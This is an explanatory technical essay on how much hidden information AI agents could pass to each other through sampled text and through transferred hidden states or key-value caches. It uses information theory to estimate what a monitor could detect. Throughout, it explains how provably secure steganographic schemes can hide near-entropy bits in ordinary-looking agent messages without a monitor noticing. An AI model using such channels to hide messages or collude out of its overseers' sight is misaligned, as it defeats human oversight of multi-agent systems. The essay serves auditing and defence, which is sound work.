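# How much hidden information AI models can pass each other in tokens and in vectors, and what quantisation does to it

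## Token messages, vector messages and the meaning of hidden capacity

Many AI systems consist of several language models, called agents, that split a task and pass each other their results. Agents mostly exchange ordinary text, but since about 2024 researchers have also built systems in which one model sends another the numbers from its internal computation instead of text. Either kind of message can carry more information than it appears to. For example, a choice between two equally natural phrasings can convey one bit, a single yes or no, to a receiver that responds to the difference. Concealing one message inside another is called steganography. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides ways to measure how much a message could conceal.

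A company that buys machine parts might use two AI agents, one to process suppliers' offers and one to place orders. The software that runs both agents, called the platform here, carries and logs every message from the first agent to the second. A monitor, which may be a person or another program, inspects the messages for hidden information. If the first agent sends "Offer B meets the specification, delivery in nine days", the monitor can check that sentence against the offers. It is much harder to check whether the wording also steers the second agent towards supplier B next month. If the first agent sends a few million numbers instead of the sentence, the monitor cannot read even the part of the message that was not meant to be hidden.

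### Tokens

The sentence about offer B is a token message. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. At each step the model computes one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. If only three tokens were possible, "approve", "reject" and "escalate", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the draw is random, the same agent with the same input can produce different sentences on different runs, even when it is hiding nothing. A token message can hide information in the choice among those possible sentences.

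One token can convey at most log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of methods for passing internal states between models, Liu (2026) puts this limit at roughly 15 to 17 bits.

### Embeddings, hidden states and caches

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and a language model works only on vectors between its input and its output. An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the input; the model looks it up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each layer in a stack then outputs a revised vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. The embedding of "nine" is the same in every sentence, but the token's hidden state halfway up the stack also reflects that the nine refers to days and that the days belong to offer B.

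The key-value cache holds vectors used by attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's hidden state. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and averages their values, giving the most weight to the best matches. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the software stores them in the cache for reuse. Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Swarm Telepathy* that a model has no other access to its earlier context during generation. A model that receives another's cache therefore carries on as if it had processed that context itself.

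Transferring a cache between two copies of one model is simple. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) appends the sender's cache to the cache of the receiving agent's own instructions, layer by layer. Because the keys also encode each token's position, the software renumbers the sender's tokens to follow the receiver's, then starts generation from the combined cache. Dimensions match automatically when the architecture is the same, as *KVMARK* (2026), a scheme for detecting tampering with caches in transit, also explains. Between different models, the dimensions may not match, and even when they do, the same numbers may represent different things. *Cache-to-Cache* (C2C, 2025) trains a small extra network to merge one model's cache into another's, but the receiving model must still process the text as well. *Swarm Telepathy* (SwaT) removes that requirement and works between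 models from different developers.

The table sets out the main methods, following Liu's survey and the summary in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026).

| Method | What the sender passes on | How it enters the receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | An average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the next-token probabilities | Joined to the input embeddings |
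| AC | The last token's hidden state at a chosen layer | Combined with the receiver's own hidden state |
| Interlat | A sequence of last-layer hidden states | Joined to the input embeddings |
| ThoughtComm | Features that a trained encoder extracts from hidden states | Through a trained prefix |
| KVComm | The cache from selected layers | Placed before the receiver's cache in the same layers |
| LatentMAS | The cache from all layers, including steps of reasoning that never became text | Placed before the receiver's cache in every layer |
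| C2C | The cache, from a different model | Merged by a trained network |
| SwaT | The cache, from a different model family | Translated by a trained network |

The range is still widening at both ends. The method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication* sends the cache of a single layer. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the transfer to hybrid models, in which some layers keep a running summary, called a recurrent state, instead of a growing cache. The sender passes on this state too, and an auditor who inspects only keys and values would miss it.

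### What vector messages gain, and who uses them

Speed is the most dependable gain, because the sender doesn't have to generate text token by token and the receiver doesn't have to process it from scratch. C2C answers about 2.5 times faster than a text exchange and scores 3.1 to 5.4% higher. Alabdulkareem and colleagues combined SwaT with a method for shrinking caches and compared the resulting cache messages with written summaries of equal length. The cache messages were on average 40% more accurate and four times faster. Liu notes that the transfer saves time overall only if the computing time it saves exceeds the time needed to set up, send, align and insert the payload, which may not be the case over a slow network.

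In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) gave each of two copies of a small model half the evidence for questions that need both halves. A compressed cache message led to exactly right answers 25.3% of the time, against 20.5% for the best text message, and the first token of the answer came after 48 milliseconds instead of 410. But a model given all the evidence as text scored only 16.8%. The cache adapter had been trained on questions from the same dataset, so some of its advantage probably comes from practice at the task.

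In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested more directly whether the content of a cache matters. They gave the sender four made-up pairings of random seven-letter strings and asked the receiver, which could not see the pairings, a question about them with four options. With LatentMAS and an 8-billion-parameter model, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a sender that had seen irrelevant pairings, it scored 23 to 25%, about chance. They also swapped in the cache from a different question on standard mathematics and science benchmarks, which the receiver could solve alone. The same model's accuracy on the mathematics set was 93.68% with either the correct or the swapped cache.

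A benchmark gain is therefore poor evidence that a cache carries useful content, and the lack of a gain is no evidence that it carries none. The channel delivered private facts almost perfectly when the receiver had a use for them. Other channels did worse on the same test. KVComm's selected layers transmitted roughly a tenth of the effect, and the released version of C2C showed no detectable transfer of the private pairings. A perfect score on a four-way question shows that the cache carried at least two bits per answer, but gives little indication of how much more it could hold.

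Vector channels can also carry information their builders never planned for. Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained SwaT only on English text, yet a text-only receiver could answer questions about pictures when the sender was a model that processes images. This makes the channel harder to audit, because the training data did not show the limits of what could pass through it.

Commercial use is harder to establish. In September, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Российские математики научили нейросети общаться без слов* (2026) that the startup Mostik had linked the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without passing text between them. The linked system performed midway between the two models at a twentieth of the large model's running cost. A model built on the approach also reached the top of the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning benchmark.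 The article describes a working system and a contest entry, not a product with customers. Rossi and colleagues have a patent pending on their system. C2C needs access to a model's internals, which in practice means models with downloadable weights, and nobody outside the big AI companies knows whether they use something similar internally, according to TechRadar's *New AI-to-AI technique replaces human 'bottleneck' with an AI 'modem'*. Such internal use should not be ruled out.

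### Four quantities, with coins

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, or equivalently how many bits it takes on average to record it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The three-token example above has 1.20 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 bits when all three tokens are equally likely.

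Mutual information is the amount that one thing reveals about another, the uncertainty about X that disappears once Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a bad line that reverses it 10% of the time. The listener started with 1 bit of uncertainty and has 0.47 bits left, so the report conveyed 0.53 bits.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input can achieve:

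C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The fair coin is the best input for the bad line, which has a capacity of 0.53 bits per toss. A coin that came up heads 90% of the time would convey only 0.21 bits per toss over the same line.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q departs from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln (P(x)/Q(x))

When computed with natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

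### Cachin's criterion

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin used this divergence to define how well a scheme hides messages. Let P be the cover distribution, the probabilities of honest messages, and Q the distribution of messages with hidden content. In the usual form of the definition, given by Wang and Moulin in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, a scheme is ε-secure if the divergence between P and Q is smaller than ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Inspecting the messages can't expose a perfectly secure scheme, because the two distributions are identical. The monitor might still notice something in what the receiving agent does next, which is what experiments on collusion examine.

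A divergence in nats means little to someone running a monitor, but it converts into a success rate. Suppose that half of all messages hide something, so the monitor starts with even odds. The best it can do is to guess, for each message, whichever of P and Q makes that message more likely. It is then right with probability ½ + δ/2, where δ = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality limits δ:

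δ ≤ √(D/2)

The proof starts with a coin that lands heads with probability p under P and q under Q. As q moves away from p, the divergence D changes at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), while 2(p − q)² changes at the rate 4(q − p). Since q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, D grows at least as fast as 2(p − q)². Both are zero when q = p, so D ≥ 2(p − q)². For messages with many possible values, we can sort the values into two groups, those more likely under P and the rest. The probability of the first group differs by exactly δ between the two distributions, and grouping cannot raise the divergence, so D ≥ 2δ².

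With D = 0.02 nats, δ is at most √0.01 = 0.1, and the monitor is right at most 55% of the time. The 60% coin shows that this limit is close to what a monitor can actually achieve. A monitor that sees one toss and guesses "doctored" on heads is right 60% of the time when the coin is doctored and 50% when it is fair, which averages to 55%.

That figure covers everything the monitor sees, which is usually more than one message. For independent messages, the divergences add up. Fifty tosses of the 60% coin amount to about 1 nat, and a monitor that counts the heads is then correct about 76% of the time. An auditor should therefore set ε for the whole log, not for each message. A looser version of Cachin's criterion, which Wang and Moulin also describe, requires only that the divergence per symbol shrink towards zero as the sequence grows. It deserves some suspicion, because the total divergence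 can still rise without limit.

*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that, in the noiseless case, a perfectly secure hidden message can carry as many bits as the entropy of the honest source. If the honest source is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, that is 0.47 bits per toss. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives perfectly secure schemes that need no secret key, for sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The two parties still need a common convention, but an auditor cannot rule out hidden messages between two agents merely because they had no chance to exchange a key.

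### Four measures of capacity

People who disagree about how much a channel can hide are often talking about different quantities. The example of sending a message of 100 coin tosses over the bad line shows how these quantities differ.

The raw ceiling is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages the format allows. For 100 coin tosses, the ceiling is 100 bits, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. It depends only on the format, so it is easy to compute and no sender can exceed it.

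The readable capacity is the amount of information the receiver can recover. It is 53 bits if 10% of the tosses arrive wrong. The gap may be far wider for vectors, because a receiving model may respond the same way to two lists of numbers that differ only in the last decimal place.

The covert capacity is the number of readable bits that can pass while a specified monitor does little better than guessing. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) sets the problem up this way, with Cachin's divergence as the limit on security and mutual information as the measure of efficiency. If the monitor inspects the coin tosses as they leave the sender and knows that honest ones land heads 90% of the time, the sender has to keep to that proportion and can pass about 21 bits.

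The residual covert capacity is the hidden capacity that remains after a defence. If the platform randomly flips more of the tosses, so that a total of 30% arrive wrong, the capacity falls from 21 bits to about 4.

The first two numbers depend on the channel and the receiver. Covert capacity also depends on what the monitor knows, so it is undefined until that is specified. With the 100 tosses, if the monitor doesn't know how honest tosses behave, the sender can use fair tosses and pass the full 53 bits. If the monitor knows the 90% figure, the sender can pass 21 bits. If the monitor can work out from the log how each honest toss should have landed, it can detect every deviation, and the covert capacity is zero.

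How alarming a vector message is also depends on what the monitor has. Cheng and colleagues treat the sender's cache as a deterministic function of its context, so the same model with the same input gives the same cache. A monitor with the log and a copy of the model can therefore compute the cache that should arrive, and would notice any change by the sender larger than the small numerical differences between machines. A monitor without them has millions of numbers and no cover distribution to compare them with. To check the sentence about offer B in the same way, the monitor would also need the random numbers the software used to draw each token.

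## Counting the bits a receiver could read

Llama-3.1-8B, a downloadable model from Meta, is a convenient example for calculating the maximum information that tokens and vectors can carry, because researchers have measured it closely. Its vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so one token carries at most log₂ 128,256, or 16.97 bits, and 64 tokens carry at most 1,086 bits. *StateBridge* (2026), which describes a method for passing hidden states between models, gives about 1,101 bits for 64 tokens from a slightly larger vocabulary.

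The same model's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, one embedding can hold at most 65,536 bits, as many as 3,862 tokens can. At 32 bits per number, the maximum doubles to 131,072 bits. Liu says a vector of 4,096 32-bit numbers can hold more than 40,000 bits, which is true, but 40,000 is less than a third of the maximum.

The key-value cache is far larger. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers for every token position:

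2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per position

65,536 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits per position

| Message in Llama-3.1-8B's format | Numbers | Raw ceiling at 16 bits per number | Same ceiling in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | none | 17 bits | 1 |
| One layer's cache, one position | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 1,931 |
| One input vector | 4,096 | 65,536 bits | 3,862 |
| Full cache, one position | 65,536 | about 1 million bits | about 61,800 |
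| Full cache, 1,000 positions | about 66 million | about 1 billion bits | about 62 million |

### Why an honest cache holds no more than its inputs

An ordinary cache comes nowhere near a billion bits, because the model calculates every number in it from tokens. Let X be the text the sender reads, S the tokens it then samples, and C the resulting cache. Each pair of X and S leads to exactly one cache, so the cache cannot be harder to predict than the pair:

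H(C) ≤ H(X) + H(S|X)

The first term is the entropy of the input and the second is the entropy that sampling adds. A thousand tokens have at most about 17,000 bits of entropy, and ordinary prose has much less because most of its words are partly predictable. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) measured this for SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on passages from books. Over 1,024 tokens, the model needed an average of 3.62 bits per token, or about 3,700 bits in total. The raw ceiling for Llama-3.1-8B's cache of a passage that long is nearly 300,000 times that total.

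Reasoning without sampling tokens doesn't change the bound. In LatentMAS, the sender feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of sampling a token. Each step adds a position to the cache and a million bits to the ceiling, but it adds no entropy because the step is deterministic.

In exact arithmetic, the cache also holds no less information than its inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in standard models two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. They also recovered exact prompts from the hidden states of a single layer. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026), so their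 algorithm can start at the first position, try candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded state, and then move to the next. They note that deliberate rounding can break the guarantee by making two different states equal.

This bound applies only to a cache that the model computed in the usual way. If the sender can alter the numbers afterwards, only the billion-bit ceiling still holds. The bound also doesn't restrict what the bits are about, only how many there are. If the first agent's context includes another supplier's confidential price, even an unaltered cache will pass that price on.

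### How much one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) looked for the most text that a model could read out of one input vector. They froze the model, placed an adjustable vector in front of a text, and changed the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted the text's tokens correctly. Each text had its own vector, which started as random numbers and was adjusted up to 5,000 times. For the larger models and longer texts, this took 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

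A text counted as restored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly. The model saw the true earlier tokens when it predicted each new one, a procedure called teacher forcing. The texts came from old books, from fan fiction published after the models' release, and from a generator that picked words at random from a list of 100,000. The test used 50 texts from the books at each length.

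Llama-3.1-8B restored up to 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector, but only 792 tokens of random words. The difference arises because the model can predict much of a book without help. To separate the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues measured the information gain:

gain = H(text) − H(text | vector)

Here H is the sum of −log₂ p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. It measures how many bits the model would still need to get the text right. The gain was nearly the same for all three kinds of text, at 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. The vector therefore seems to hold a roughly fixed number of bits, which can encode more tokens when the text is easier to predict.

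Dividing the gain by the count of numbers in the vector gives the bits per number, and dividing the gain by the raw ceiling gives the share of that ceiling the model could use.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Text | Longest text restored | Information gain | Bits per number | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | Books | 512 tokens | 2,120 bits | 1.04 | 6.5% |
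| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | Random words | 316 tokens | 2,265 bits | 1.11 | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | Books | 1,024 tokens | 3,292 bits | 1.07 | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | Random words | 460 tokens | 3,383 bits | 1.10 | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | Books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits | 1.19 | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits | 1.11 | 6.9% |

Kuratov and colleagues list 4,096 numbers per vector for the 3-billion-parameter model, but the released version uses 3,072. With 4,096, the result for books would be 0.80 bits per number.

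The paper also reports a rate of use that is higher because it is counted in tokens. The vector let Llama-3.1-8B predict 1,094 more tokens of a book correctly, which is 28% of the 3,862-token ceiling. That ceiling was calculated at 17 bits per token, but a token in a book needs only a few, so 7% is the right figure for comparing bits with bits.

The regularity across the three Llama models does not extend to every model. Pythia-1.4B, an older model with vectors of 2,048 numbers, reached only 0.39 bits per number on books. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, restored 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

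Part of the capacity is unused because different vectors can produce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for one text from different starting points, they found vectors that were far apart but all produced it. A model that reads only the text can't distinguish between them. But an agent that could save the raw numbers and run a program on them could read all 65,536 bits, so the 7% figure applies only when the vector goes straight into the model's input.

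### What changes when the text must be perfect

A model can score 99% under teacher forcing and still fail completely when it generates the text by itself. Tarasov and colleagues found that the remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens. In free generation, one wrong token at the start throws off everything after it. With 1,568 tokens in one vector, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.96% under teacher forcing but averaged 40% when it generated freely.

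They therefore lengthened each text one token at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens and 4,391 bits, or 1.07 bits per number. So the stricter test lowers the estimate only slightly, although another set of their runs averaged 3,028 bits.

The number of bits measured depends as much on the search method as on the test. When the search was confined to 256 dimensions, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,697 tokens and 4,814 bits. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the gain rose from 1,208 bits to 3,271, or from 0.6 to 1.6 bits per number, with a vector of the same size. All these figures are lower bounds on what the models could read, and a better search could raise them again.

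Capacity also depends on the receiver's depth. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, briefly retrained them and repeated the measurement. Qwen3-8B restored 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The exception was SmolLM2-1.7B, which did better with eight layers than with all 24. An auditor should redo the estimate whenever the platform replaces the receiving model, even if the message format stays the same.

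A vector packed this full also interferes with the receiver's other work. With such a vector in front of the original text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 62% to 41%. On a test that required written-out answers, accuracy fell to almost zero. A sender would probably have to send less information to keep the receiver useful.

### What a bit count alone can limit

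If the platform rounds each number in a 4,096-number vector to 8 bits, the raw ceiling is 32,768 bits. At 4 bits per number it is 16,384, and at 2 bits it is 8,192. All three ceilings are above the 4,866 bits that Llama-3.1-8B was measured to read before rounding. The ceiling falls below that figure only at 1 bit per number, where it is 4,096 bits.

A bit limit alone therefore guarantees little until it falls to about one bit per number. This is an inference from the measured gains, because neither team rounded its vectors. Coarse rounding might destroy the optimised vectors well above that limit, but a sender could also search for vectors that survive it. How much information rounding removes depends on the quantiser's design. SmolLM2-1.7B's measured capacity is 1.6 bits per number, so even a 2-bit limit would be close to it.

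### What an ordinary forward pass leaves in a vector

A receiver can read more from an optimised vector than a normal sender can write into one. Kuratov and colleagues adjusted each vector thousands of times, using the receiver's weights to work out which changes would help. An agent that processes an offer runs its model forward once per token and passes on the resulting numbers. Kuratov and colleagues report that encoders that compress text this way typically fit no more than about 10 tokens into a vector without loss, compared with about 1,500 for their search. At three or four bits per token, 10 tokens carry about 30 to 40 bits.

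Much of this gap comes from how models are trained. To predict the next token, a model usually needs only a few of the earlier ones, and attention lets it look those up in the cache. Training therefore doesn't reward packing the whole text into the latest hidden state.

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) measured how much of the input can be recovered from the latest state. He froze several models, took the last layer's hidden state at the last token, and trained a second network to reconstruct the input from it. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the network recovered 34.8% of the tokens in a 16-token text, 11.2% at 64 tokens and 5.3% at 512. The same method recovered 4.7% at 512 tokens from a small untrained model, so at that length the Llama figure may reflect little more than good guesses at common words.

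This is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that the last state identifies the prompt. Two prompts can produce states that differ only slightly, which is enough for the proof but may be too little for a network that has to turn the state back into text. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts only by using the states at every position, and left an efficient method for the last state alone to future work. A monitor with the model's weights and time to search may therefore be able to read more from a layer of states than the receiving agent does.

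Training can close much of the gap. Badger trained a small transformer to reproduce its input, and it restored 95.4% of 256 tokens from a single vector. A related design without attention restored 99.6%. These senders need no separate search for each text, but they need a decoder trained to match. Tarasov and colleagues still regard a fast compressor whose vectors an ordinary model can also interpret as an unsolved problem. Fast reading is easier. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025), a frozen model accurately produced many tokens in one forward pass from specially optimised vectors.

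An auditor can therefore use a low estimate for an untrained sender that only runs forward passes. If the operator has trained the sender and receiver together, it is safer to assume about one bit per number.

### What trained and working channels carry

Researchers who build vector channels mostly measure accuracy rather than bits. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested LatentMAS with two Qwen3 models, using the same kind of swap as Cheng and colleagues and adding a comparison with no message. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the messages raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about a different problem still raised it by 8.3. Across their tests, the effect of the messages' content ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 6.7. These estimates are rough because each test had only 40 to 100 questions.

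Vector messages do carry content to the receiver in other systems. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents built on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. When an adapter had been trained for the task, removing or replacing the vector message changed the receiver's answers in the predicted direction.

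Sending part of the cache can work as well as sending all of it. KITE, the single-layer method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, selects the layer whose cache best preserves the receiver's behaviour. On a set of easy science questions, it cut the average message for Qwen3-4B from 100.9 million numbers to 2.8 million, while accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.7%. Adding more layers generally made the results worse. At 16 bits per number, the smaller message can still hold at most about 45 million bits.

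KITE's receiver was also given the question, which may be why one layer was enough. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the question matters. It divided Qwen3-4B's cache into 288 groups, one for each set of keys and values in each layer, and set some of them to zero. When the receiver was given the question, keeping 10 groups gave 88.3% accuracy on school mathematics problems, against 91.7% for the full cache. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

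They then trained adapters between Qwen3 models of different sizes and gave the receiver only the converted cache. The receiver still answered 82 to 91% of the school mathematics problems correctly, so the cache must have conveyed most of what mattered in the question. In another test, two agents each read documents before anyone had asked a question. A third agent later received the question and both caches. In one configuration, it gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time, against 24% when it got the documents as text. Training on the task probably explains part of that advantage. But because the first two agents read the documents without the question, the result suggests that their caches preserved a broad range of facts from the documents.

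Like the four-way test of private pairings, such scores establish only a bit or two per answer. The best of these adapters scored 93.6% on four-option science questions that the receiver never saw, which proves that the receiver got at least 1.6 bits per answer.

Statistical estimates have a similar limit. For text, *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) estimates the mutual information between a document and its summary from the probabilities that language models assign to the summary's tokens. A vector message has no such probabilities. Zhang and Emu point out that sample size limits any estimate that makes no assumptions about the data. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of messages, so a thousand messages can establish at most about 10 bits. To establish thousands of bits, an auditor has to choose the content, search for a vector that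 encodes it, and check whether the receiver reproduces it, as Kuratov and colleagues did.

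## Estimating what token messages can hide

The first agent could word its report on offer B in many acceptable ways, and the software normally uses random numbers to pick one. If it uses a secret instead, and the secret looks as random as those numbers, each sentence still appears as often as it would with no secret. But a receiver that knows how sentences correspond to secrets can work out the secret from the sentence.

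### The entropy bound

Let M be the hidden message, S the text that carries it and C an honest text. In a perfectly secure scheme S and C have the same distribution, so

I(M;S) = H(S) − H(S|M) ≤ H(S) = H(C)

The number of hidden bits therefore can't exceed the entropy of honest text. A key shared by sender and receiver doesn't raise this limit, because knowing the key can only make the text more predictable.

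The entropy of a text is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An auditor who has the sender's model, context and settings can estimate the average entropy per token, in bits, by averaging −log₂ p over the tokens in a sample of honest messages, where p is again the probability the model gives each token.

Suppose only four tokens are possible at some point, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8:

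H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

The raw ceiling for four possible tokens is 2 bits per token. A sender reaches it only by using all four equally often, which adds 0.25 bits (0.17 nats) of divergence per token. A monitor that saw one token would correctly guess whether it carried a hidden message 62.5% of the time. After 20 tokens, it would be right about 91% of the time if it compared how often the most common token and the two rarest appeared. A sender that accepts a small, fixed risk of detection over the whole log can send slightly more than the entropy, but the excess grows only with the square root of the text's length.

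### The two coupling theorems

A coupling is a joint distribution for two random quantities whose separate distributions are already fixed. Here one quantity is the encrypted message, which the key makes uniformly random whatever the original message was. The other is honest text. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and co-workers proved two theorems about such couplings in 2023, which Sokota and colleagues restate:

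- An encoding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message with the cover distribution.
- Among perfectly secure procedures, one conveys the most information if and only if its coupling has the lowest possible joint entropy.

The first theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Any encoding procedure gives a joint distribution of encrypted messages and texts, and perfect security means that the texts in it have exactly the honest distribution. The second follows from an identity, which *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) also uses:

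I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Since H(X) and H(Y) are fixed, the only way to increase the mutual information is to reduce the joint entropy.

In the four-token example, the encrypted message is one of eight equally likely possibilities, so it carries 3 bits. The table shows a minimum-entropy coupling.

| Token | Probability | Messages that lead to it | Bits the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
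| A | 1/2 | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 of 8 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 1 of 8 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 1 of 8 | 3 |

The tokens appear exactly as often as in honest text, and the receiver learns 1.75 bits on average. The joint entropy is 3 bits, so the identity also gives 3 + 1.75 − 3 = 1.75 bits. A sender that ignored the message and drew a token at random would also be using a coupling and would be perfectly secure, but the joint entropy would be 4.75 bits and the receiver would learn nothing.

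Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large cases. That difficulty gives an auditor little protection. Sokota and colleagues cite a fast approximation that comes within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. Whole texts have too many possibilities even for this approximation, so practical schemes build the coupling token by token. These schemes are not guaranteed to come close to the minimum, but their measured results do.

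A coupling also leaves the quality of the sender's work unchanged, because honest and doctored outputs have the same distribution. An auditor therefore can't expect a drop in performance to expose a well-made scheme. Sokota and colleagues showed this with two simple video games, in which a program hid model-written messages in its choice of moves and kept its perfect score.

### How close published schemes come

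Early perfectly secure schemes hid a share of bits that shrank towards zero as the text grew, according to *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. Schemes that use language models can now hide nearly as many bits as the text's entropy allows. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) had three models continue the opening words of web pages and hid 128 random bits in each text. Llama-2-7b's text carried 3.57 bits per token, so the message took about 36 tokens. Across the three models, the scheme used about 100% of the entropy. Some measured shares were slightly above 100% because the samples were finite.

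*SparSamp* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested a different scheme on models that continued film reviews. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) gave chat models ordinary user requests, which is closer to what agents do.

| Model | Task | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Continue a web page | 5.93 | 100% | Yan and Murawaki |
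| OPT-1.3b | Continue a web page | 4.70 | 101% | Yan and Murawaki |
| Llama-2-7b | Continue a web page | 3.57 | 101% | Yan and Murawaki |
| Qwen-2.5 | Continue a film review | 3.31 | 96% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3 | Continue a film review | 2.66 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2 | Answer a request | 1.60 | 99% | Pang and Bai |
| Mistral v0.3 | Answer a request | 0.79 | 98% | Pang and Bai |
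| Llama-3 | Answer a request | 0.67 | 99% | Pang and Bai |

Pang and Bai measured the share against the information in the texts actually generated. This information is the sum of −log₂ p, which on average equals the entropy.

The rate for Llama-3 is four times lower when it answers requests than when it continues reviews. The main reason is probably the task, since a request narrows the range of good answers and chat training narrows it further. The two teams may also have used different versions of the model. The models in the table are all small and were released between 2019 and 2024, so an auditor of a newer system should measure its entropy rather than use the table's figures.

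Even the lowest rate, 0.67 bits per token, is enough to do harm, though it is only 4% of the 17-bit ceiling. At that rate, about five tokens could hide three bits, enough to single out one of eight suppliers, and a 300-token report could hide about 200 bits.

Older schemes did much worse on the same chat models. Meteor, published in 2021, hid 0.36 bits per token in Llama-3's answers, just over half of what was available. Pang and Bai explain that such schemes decode each token separately. When one token is far more likely than the rest, many messages lead to it, so the older schemes hide fewer bits or none. The basic version of another scheme, Discop, is limited by the probability of the most likely token alone, which in the four-token example would allow 1 bit instead of 1.75. Newer schemes use later tokens to distinguish between messages that earlier tokens left ambiguous. An auditor who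 estimated capacity from an older scheme would have underestimated it by almost half, so entropy is the safer figure.

A scheme can use all the available entropy without being perfectly secure. In Yan and Murawaki's tests, a method based on arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, hid 5.86 bits per token in GPT-2's text, but the output diverged from the model's normal distribution by about 0.002 bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens that adds up to about 1.35 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality a monitor could then be right at most 91% of the time. With zero divergence, the monitor's accuracy would stay at 50% however long the log is.

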